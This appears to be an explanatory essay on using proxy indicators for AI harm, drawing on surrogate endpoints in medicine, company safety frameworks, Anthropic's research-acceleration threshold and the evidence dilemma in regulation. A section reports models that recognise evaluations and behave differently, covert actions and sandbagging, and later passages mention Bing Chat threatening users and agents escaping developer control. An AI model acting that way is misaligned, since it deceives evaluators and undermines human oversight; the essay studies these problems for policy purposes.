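A failure rate is only a proxy for harm, even when it is measured well. A regulator who acts on a test score assumes that a higher score means more danger to people. Medicine has relied on similar assumptions for decades, and many patients died because one of them was wrong.

### Blood pressure and irregular heartbeats

A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that doctors use in place of the outcome patients care about. The standard example is blood pressure (Ellenberg, 1993, *Surrogate endpoints*). Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but large trials had shown that doing so prevents heart attacks and strokes. The makers of a new blood-pressure drug therefore only have to show that it lowers blood pressure, which takes much less time than waiting to see whether it prevents heart attacks and strokes.

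Extra heartbeats proved to be a misleading surrogate, though they had once looked equally good. People who have them often after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Researchers enrolled only patients whose extra beats had responded to a drug, then gave 755 of them encainide or flecainide and 743 a placebo. They stopped early, after following patients for an average of ten months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely as those on placebo to die of a heart-rhythm disturbance and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause. The drugs suppressed the harmless extra beats but could also set off fatal rhythms.

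In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate, which *Informed decision‐making* gives in mathematical form. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome and account for the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. If we know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of the outcome. Extra heartbeats met the first requirement but not the second. Two patients in CAST with equally few extra beats had very different prospects if only one of them was taking flecainide.

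*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this a very high and probably unrealistic standard. It is also hard to verify. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma* examined whether relapse or death within two or three years could stand in for five-year survival in a cancer of the upper throat. Once the researchers accounted for early relapses and deaths, the treatment had no statistically significant further effect, so they concluded that the surrogate had passed. But a trial can also produce that result if it is too small to detect the remaining effect.

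A bigger problem for AI is that researchers need data on the true outcome to validate a surrogate. The trials that established blood pressure as a surrogate counted heart attacks and strokes. If an AI failure has never hurt anyone, researchers have no harm to count, so no indicator of that failure can meet Prentice's standard.

### Four tests for an AI indicator

A less demanding standard can still identify bad indicators. One requirement is a causal link between the indicator and the harm, so that whatever lowers the indicator also lowers the risk.

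An indicator also needs enough *lead time*. Suppose a warning sign appears nine months before the harm. If a company takes two months to measure it, outside reviewers take three months to check the result, and engineers take five months to build a safeguard, the safeguard arrives a month late.

The indicator should also be hard to game. A company can train a model on questions that resemble the test, and a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Someone should set the threshold in advance, because a company that chooses it after seeing the result can always pick one that the result doesn't cross.

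The table applies these tests to the main candidates.

| Indicator | Rare failures | Latent failures | Hard-to-trace harms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations: what a model can do | Shows that a disaster is possible, not how likely it is | Yes, if testers look for the right ability | No | Causal link: the ability may never lead to harm |
| Propensity tests: how often a model misbehaves when it can | Yes, if the test recreates the right conditions | Yes, on the same condition | Partly, such as how often replies flatter users | Gaming: models may recognise the test |
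| Safeguard failure rates: how many forbidden requests get through | Yes, for known methods of attack | Yes, if testers find the hole before attackers do | No | Gaming: attackers invent new methods |
| Autonomy: what agents may do without approval | Only how many chances a failure has to do damage | Only how far a fault could spread | No | Threshold: no obvious level at which to act |
| Scale of deployment | Only how many chances a failure has to occur | No | Not without data on outcomes | Threshold: wide use is not itself dangerous |
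| Repeated surveys and cohort studies of users | Seldom, because samples are too small | Slow harms that have begun to show | Yes, with a good comparison group | Lead time: some harm has already happened |

Safeguard failure rates have a fairly direct causal link to misuse, because a harmful request usually has to get past the safeguards first. Companies can also set targets for these rates in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target of building an internal system that found ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as everyone in its *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met the target in October, after comparing the system with bounties run from April to September. Anthropic judged the result itself, but comparing the system with outsiders makes the result more informative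 than a success rate alone.

However, a filter's failure rate matters only where the filter is running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of that name, describes how Anthropic had a gap in its filters for eleven months without noticing.

Autonomy and scale mainly measure exposure. Suppose agents take ten million actions, ten of which would do serious damage, and human reviewers catch nine in ten of the harmful actions they check. If people review every action, one harmful action gets through. If they review only half, about five or six get through, even though the model is the same. An increase in autonomy is therefore a reason to reassess a system that was safe enough under closer supervision.

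Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee agents' actions, and how companies divide their computing power. Outsiders would have to be able to verify these figures. When METR assessed Anthropic in 2026, the company dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between capabilities and safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

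### Asking users how they are

Slow damage to users' moods, friendships or skills happens outside the conversation, so tests of a model cannot measure it and researchers have to study the users. In a *repeated survey*, they ask a new sample of people the same questions each time, and in a *cohort study* they follow the same people over several years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) recommends real-world trials of mental-health effects with a cautious, gradual release, as with new drugs.

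A questionnaire can reveal a small effect with far fewer people than hospital records can. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1% in hospital treatment for depression takes about 163,000 people in each group. Suppose instead that everyone answers questions about their distress, that the scores follow a bell curve, and that the most distressed 1% end up in hospital. A product that moved everybody's score up by 0.036 standard deviations would raise that share to 1.1%. By the same statistical standard, detecting the shift in the average would take

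n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.036² ≈ 12,000 people in each group.

Comparing group averages works only if the product affects everybody slightly. If it moved one user in 1,000 by three standard deviations and left the others alone, the average would shift by 0.003 standard deviations, and researchers would need about 1.7 million people in each group to detect the shift. As in CAST, the substitute measurement can miss how the treatment causes harm.

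Researchers also need to start early, because they cannot go back and measure how people felt before using the product. They should expect some of the worst affected to stop answering, which would make the product look safer than it is. Releasing a new feature to randomly chosen users first would again provide the best comparison group.

### Risk indicators in company policies

Many AI companies have safety policies that tie precautions to indicators. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea from industries such as nuclear power. It starts with a *risk tolerance*, the most risk that society will accept, such as a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A *key risk indicator* measures something that raises the risk, usually a model's capability. A *key control indicator* measures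 how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator has to reach a matching threshold.

Suppose we will tolerate at most 0.01 serious cyberattacks a year, and 20 criminal groups each try once a year to carry one out using a model. If each attempt would succeed 5% of the time without safeguards, we would expect one attack a year, so the safeguards must stop 99% of the attempts. If the next model raises the success rate to 10%, they must stop 99.5%.

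The hardest part is relating a test score to the 5%. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts on, for example, which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by ten percentage points. The threshold is then only as good as the experts' guesses, which nobody can check against real attacks until the attacks happen.

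Few companies had adopted anything this specific by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most scored close to zero on plans for finding risks not already listed. The study measured written commitments rather than what companies did. SaferAI produced both the study and the framework of Campos and colleagues, so the low scores partly mean that companies had not adopted SaferAI's approach.

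Anthropic has since rewritten its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has *capability thresholds* for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, sabotage by AI systems in important positions, and automating research. Most of these describe an ability in words, such as significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving the evaluations open avoids tying the policy to a test that may soon be too easy, but it gives the company more room to interpret its own results.

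### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

The research threshold is the most exact. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic also meets it if AI capabilities are advancing at twice the pace they would without much help from AI and twice their best sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the pace would make it 81-fold.

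Faster research does not hurt anybody directly. Anthropic treats it as a warning because it could bring every other danger on the list sooner.

In 2026, the company's position changed within three months:

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic's public risk report puts AI's acceleration of progress below a factor of two |
| October 26 | Its share prospectus warns that it may not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
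| November 2 | An amended prospectus adds that this has already happened, and that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before |
| November 9 | Anthropic says its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, but that this is uncertain |
| November 10 | Anthropic says it has met the threshold |

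The last two statements are compatible because the first concerns one model, while the second concerns the company's overall pace and what it expects from future models (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The policy explicitly allows this, since it applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling.

It makes sense to count expectations because measured progress lags behind actual progress. If the pace doubled three months ago, the average over the last 12 months would be only 1.25 times the old rate, and it would take another nine months to reach double.

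METR had staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reported that METR found progress on an index of benchmark scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

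In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low. The August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two, and according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), figures in the private version implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concluded from the November findings that it had (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

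Fixing the threshold at two did not settle whether it had been met, because the uncertainty in the estimate of 1.97 was much larger than its distance from two. Anthropic could improve the rule by also deciding in advance how to handle such cases, for example by treating the threshold as met whenever the upper end of the uncertainty interval exceeds two.

METR published its review 16 weeks after July 15. At twice the old pace, those weeks would bring as much progress as 32 weeks used to.

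An indicator that moves earlier could save some of that time. Cotra estimates that AI must speed up researchers' work by perhaps ten times to double overall progress, because progress also depends on computing power and good ideas get harder to find. If so, researchers' productivity would double well before the pace of progress did. Readers could have taken the threshold in an earlier version of Anthropic's policy to mean doubled productivity, until Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1.

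But productivity is hard to measure. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because people answer such questions unreliably. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower.

Benchmarks become less sensitive as models improve. A model that solves 95 tasks out of 100 can gain only five more, however much better it gets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* notes that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the most that METR could measure without new tasks. METR staff report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

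Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The prospectus doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind, or how much acceleration it expects and when. Acting on expectations therefore gives more time to respond but makes the indicator easier to game, since a company could declare the threshold met or unmet when it suited. Publishing dated forecasts of benchmark scores would help, because outsiders could compare them with the actual scores without learning how the company achieved those scores.

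### When a model recognises the test

Tests of capability and propensity can also mislead if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Given one test and one real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

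A model's awareness of being tested can change the results. In another study that year, OpenAI and Apollo Research altered models' written reasoning to raise or lower this awareness, and the models took more covert actions when it was lower. By July 2026, Casper and Mindermann were calling behaviour that undermines human control, including evaluation awareness, "a major challenge to safety testing in practice".

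Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 20% of tests. Its measured rate is 4%. A newer model misbehaves in 8% of real situations and recognises 60% of tests, so its measured rate falls to 3.2% even though it misbehaves more often in real situations than the older model.

A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the model recognised some of the tests. If a model passes 1,000 tests but recognises 800 of them as tests, only the other 200 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real. By the rule of three, it could still misbehave in up to 1.5% of such situations, rather than the 0.3% calculated from all 1,000 tests.

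Evaluators cannot correct for this just by scaling up the measured rate, because recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, as it may have done in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise. The measured rate may then be higher than it would be if the model believed that people could get hurt.

Capability tests have a related problem called *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Developers can partly counter this by training the model further on the task, which may bring out the hidden ability. Developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, but the two models may share blind spots.

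### Does capability predict harm?

Sceptics of capability thresholds argue that what a model can do is weak evidence of what will happen. A biological attack requires someone who wants to carry one out, gets past the safeguards, obtains the materials and succeeds in the laboratory. Casper and Mindermann report that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, but answering questions well does not show that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help. Experts also disagree about what capability evidence means. In *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues report that some observers see companies' use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a routine extension of existing software.

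Defenders of capability tests reply that the tests can show what a model is unable to do, which is useful even if they don't predict harm. If a model cannot break into a computer system even with good tools and expert help, it will not succeed as a hacker, whatever it tries to do. Safety researchers call this an *inability argument*. Under Anthropic's policy, an early case for a model's safety may rely heavily on such limits. A regulator can use the argument before anyone has been hurt, which is a great advantage when harm is rare.

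If a model fails a thorough capability test, that is strong evidence against harms that depend on the capability, but passing shows only that such harms are possible. Capability tests therefore become less reassuring as models improve and pass more of them, and companies have to rely more on safeguards and on the model's own tendencies, which are harder to measure. A failed test is also weaker evidence for open-weight models, because somebody else can train them further after the test. And it isn't evidence against harms that require no special ability, such as a user becoming dependent on a chatbot.

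*Uplift studies* measure something closer to real harm than benchmarks do. Researchers give some volunteers access to a model and test whether they complete a task better than volunteers without it. If novices do no better with the model, a high benchmark score is less worrying. For safety, the volunteers usually work on a harmless substitute for the dangerous task, so researchers still have to judge how well the substitute represents the real one.

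## Should regulators wait for evidence of harm?

When no indicator can fully replace observed harm, regulators have to act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence while people use the product. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The best AI models improve from month to month, but a major law usually takes years to pass and take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and most of its rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027.

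In 1980, David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is hard. Bengio and colleagues point out that a few AI models already underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so fixing a fault after release can disrupt all of them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later, which applies to rules as much as to technologies.

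### The case for requiring evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) opposes the view that AI regulation should wait for more evidence, and collects statements from people who hold it. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wants governments to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems.

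One argument for waiting is that early rules can entrench mistakes. California and New York decide which models to regulate by how much computing power went into training them. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. Such a rule may miss a dangerous model and burden a safer one, and changing it requires another law.

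Speculative risks are also hard to rank. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 book that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". A regulator who acts on such estimates may spend its limited staff and money on whichever danger has the most persuasive advocates.

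Forgone benefits are also harms. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives resistance to self-driving cars as an example. By Waymo's figures, about 47 more serious crashes would probably have happened if regulators had kept its cars off the road until somebody proved that they caused fewer deaths than human drivers. That proof would never have come, because it requires a great deal of driving on real roads.

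### The case against a high bar

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the existing evidence is biased, so requiring a high standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks.

Companies choose what to disclose, so if regulators act only on documented harm, a company can delay them by not documenting it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, which other developers could have learned from. Lawyers also advise companies to be careful about recording dangers, since an engineer's email about a design fault may be used against the company in a lawsuit.

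Discrimination by AI is also harder to measure than some other harms because the people affected often cannot see it, as with the health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said there had not been "massive evidence" of such discrimination, but some of it may have gone unnoticed.

A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine successful flights before it broke apart in 1986. Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a one-in-eleven chance of failure on the next flight after nine successes.

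Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for evidence with earlier campaigns by the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers called for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies. Their criticism is that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose.

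By 1965, the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence. The evidence for many AI risks is thin, which weakens the comparison with tobacco. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an argument more carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. Some biases also exaggerate danger. Journalists prefer dramatic failures, and researchers who find an alarming behaviour get more attention than those who find nothing.

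Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning a use. *Process* regulation limits how they do it, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the UK one.

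They call the cost of registering models "practically negligible" next to AI's possible harms. That is plausible for a form that a large company fills in once, but less obvious for all 15 measures together, which include outside risk assessments and regular monitoring reports.

### Producing evidence and building resilience

In July 2025, the same 17 researchers and three others took a middle position, arguing that when evidence is lacking, policymakers should adopt policies that help produce it sooner. Governments could encourage companies to test models before release, require them to tell the public more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They could also protect independent researchers, who risk losing access or facing legal action if they try to break a model's safeguards.

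This is close to what Casper and colleagues want. Both groups want governments to collect evidence now and accept that restrictions on products may need more evidence. They differ in emphasis. The 20 researchers want to concentrate on marginal risk, while Casper and colleagues worry that a demand to measure it will become an excuse for delay.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have since argued that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want society's safety to depend mainly on making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They criticise both people who focus only on slowing AI progress and people who want to keep existing institutions unchanged.

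Some kinds of resilience avoid much of the evidence dilemma. A hospital that patches its software and keeps offline backups is safer from attackers whether or not they use AI, so it can justify the expense without knowing how dangerous AI is. Sellers of biological materials who screen their customers make an attack harder even if no AI model ever helps to plan one. But resilience takes time to build, and it is a less obvious remedy for slow harms such as dependence on a chatbot, where people may not know they need protection.

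### A rule for deciding

A simple rule helps to test these arguments. A regulator should act when

probability of harm × avoidable loss > cost of acting.

The avoidable loss is only the harm that regulatory action would prevent. The downsides of acting include any benefits that users lose.

Suppose a regulator suspects that a chatbot's memory feature raises the share of users who need hospital treatment for depression from 1% to 1.1% a year. With ten million users, that would mean 10,000 extra patients. If we value the harm at $20,000 each, the loss is $200 million a year. A safeguard would prevent 60% of it, or $120 million, and would cost $15 million a year. The regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the suspicion is right. Then

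0.20 × $120 million = $24 million,

which is more than $15 million, so the safeguard is worthwhile even though the feature is probably harmless. Acting makes sense whenever the probability is above 15/120, or 12.5%. A regulator who insisted on being 95% sure would be following the rule only if the safeguard cost $114 million a year, nearly as much as the harm it would prevent.

The rule so far ignores the option of finding out more. Suppose the feature will be in use for five years, and a one-year study would settle whether it is harmful. If it is, the safeguard brings a net gain of $105 million a year. If it isn't, the safeguard wastes $15 million a year. Leaving aside the cost of the study, the expected results are:

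| Policy | Calculation (millions of dollars) | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent safeguard now | 5 × (24 − 15) | $45 million |
| Wait for the study, then act only if the feature is harmful | 0.20 × 4 × 105 | $84 million |
| Temporary safeguard now, kept only if the feature is harmful | (24 − 15) + 0.20 × 4 × 105 | $93 million |

Waiting beats a permanent safeguard because it has an 80% chance of avoiding four years of pointless expense. A temporary safeguard is better still because it protects people during the study. But if everyone received it at once, the researchers would have no comparison group. Giving it to a random half of users in the first year would provide one and still be worth about $88 million.

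These results depend on what people can reverse. If the regulator could never repeal the safeguard, the third policy would be unavailable and waiting would be best. But suppose that, after another year, users relied on the feature so much that a safeguard would prevent only $40 million of harm a year. Waiting would then be worth $20 million, and even a permanent safeguard now would be better. Critics of early regulation worry mainly that rules are hard to repeal, while its defenders worry mainly that technologies are hard to withdraw.

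Whether to wait also depends on how long the study would take. In the original example, a permanent safeguard is better than waiting if the study takes longer than about 2.9 years. For a harm that appears as slowly as mesothelioma from asbestos, a study could take decades.

The rule is hard to apply to extreme risks. Suppose an AI system might cause $1 trillion of damage, and a restriction costing $1 billion would remove the danger. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability of that damage is above one in 1,000. If one expert estimates one in 100 and another estimates one in 100,000, the rule leads to opposite decisions, and there may be no data to show which estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in such cases, although the rule does at least identify the number on which the experts disagree.

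The moderate version of the *precautionary principle* lets governments act against a serious danger before the science is certain. The strictest version forbids anything that might cause a disaster. Taken literally, it can forbid both releasing an AI model and banning it, because the ban might also cause a disaster, for example by delaying a model that would have helped to stop a pandemic.

### How often are early warnings wrong?

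If most precautionary rules turned out to be mistakes, regulators would have good reason to wait. Hansen and Tickner examined whether they do in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had taken action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

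Of the 88 cases, only four qualified. About a third were real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where critics had looked at only some of the dangers.

The most expensive of the four began in January 1976, when soldiers at an American army base caught a new strain of swine flu and one of them died. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome occurred in one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others. The epidemic never came, and the government faced more than 4,100 lawsuits, which brought the total cost to over $200 million.

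Acting on what turns out to be a false alarm can still be a good decision. The flu pandemic of 1968 cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 7%. But the government overlooked a better option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. One adviser suggested this, but others feared that distribution would then take too long, and the committee never properly discussed it.

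The evidence doesn't fully support Hansen and Tickner's conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their chapter draws on an earlier study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that this study called many uncertain risks real without evidence of harm, for example by sometimes treating a statistical association as proof of a cause. If Cox is right, the researchers may have found few false alarms because of how they classified the risks.

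Their definition also makes false alarms hard to confirm. Showing that a risk does not exist takes a lot of data, as the rule of three suggests, and banning a product stops people from collecting more. If half of the roughly 30 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to about 19.

The 88 cases are not a representative sample of precautionary rules, since most came from a few books by critics of regulation. Neither 4 nor 19 out of 88 is therefore a good estimate of the share of such rules that are mistaken. The case studies in the agency's first volume have the opposite problem. They were all dangers on which governments had failed to act, so they cannot show how many similar warnings turned out to be false alarms. The histories of asbestos and Vioxx have the same limitation. A fairer test would start with warnings listed before the outcomes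 were known and follow all of them for decades.

### Between waiting and banning

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the evidence dilemma. Companies and governments can agree to add safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, or they can require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The table adds two more options.

| Policy | What happens while evidence is missing | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
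|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | The product stays in use until a test result or event triggers a safeguard | Dangers that people can describe in advance | The trigger may come too late |
| Staged release | A small group uses the product first | Failures that are fairly common and appear quickly | Very rare or slow failures get through |
| Mandatory disclosure | The product stays in use while others examine its record | Faults that the developer already knows about | Disclosure alone does not stop harm |
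| Burden of proof on the developer | The product stays off the market | Severe harms that nobody can undo | Useful products may be impossible to prove safe |

An *if-then commitment* names a condition and the response to it before anyone knows whether the condition will be met. For example, a developer might promise that if novices using its model can complete a hard step in making a weapon, it will not release the model until testers can no longer get that help from it. People who disagree about how soon models will have this ability can still agree on what to do if they do. How well the commitment works depends on its threshold, and someone other than the developer should check whether the model has crossed it.

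*Staged release* limits the number of people a failure can reach. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000. If 30,000 people try it first, it will harm about three of them on average, with a 95% chance of harming at least one. If 100 million people got it at once, it would harm about 10,000. But a failure that affects one user in a million has only a 3% chance of appearing in the first group. Staged release also fails if nobody traces the harm to the product, or if the first stage is too short to reveal a harm that develops slowly, as Vioxx's did. For open-weight models, the first stage has to come before the weights are published.

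*Mandatory disclosure* is the cheapest of the four options and the easiest to reverse. Existing reporting laws already require some disclosure, mostly after harm has occurred, but governments could also require companies to share test results and safety plans. Companies would then be less able to delay regulation by withholding data. Someone would still need to read the documents and have the authority to act on them.

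The *burden of proof* determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chatbot's memory feature is harmful. A regulator who had to prove harm could not require the safeguard, whereas a company that had to prove safety could not offer the feature without it. Putting the burden on developers also gives them a reason to produce evidence, which they can usually do more cheaply than anyone else.

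Complete proof of safety is too much to ask, however. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million uses without a failure, and Bengio and colleagues report that computer scientists cannot yet give reliable numerical guarantees about AI behaviour. A strict burden of proof would therefore amount to a ban. A more workable rule would require stronger evidence as the possible loss grows and becomes harder to undo. For example, a new writing assistant might need only ordinary tests, while an agent that controls a power grid would need much stronger evidence of safety.

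### What would change each side's mind?

Those who want evidence first should reconsider if tests identify a path to disaster well in advance, a disaster then follows that path, and nobody can reverse the damage. Less dramatic evidence should count too. If novices using a model completed dangerous tasks that similar novices with a search engine could not, that result would measure marginal risk. The break-ins of 2026 have shown that agents can escape their developers' control and attack outsiders, but not that such an escape can cause mass casualties, which is what the members of Congress had in mind.

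Casper and colleagues' case would weaken if governments collected companies' records for several years and found little that the companies had not already published, or if the paperwork took safety staff away from more useful work. The middle position would be hard to defend if studies kept arriving after companies had replaced the models studied. Producing evidence faster would then not be enough, and governments would have to slow releases or act on less evidence.

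Kapoor and colleagues plan to test part of their view by repeatedly asking AI agents to do open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. If later agents produced work that experts accepted, and companies put such agents in charge of important decisions within months, that would weaken the argument that institutions will slow AI's effects enough for society to adapt.

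Supporters of precaution should change their minds if most of the warnings that regulators acted on from the start proved false, and the resulting rules did more harm than they prevented. A few false alarms would not be enough, because a rule against a severe danger can be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely.
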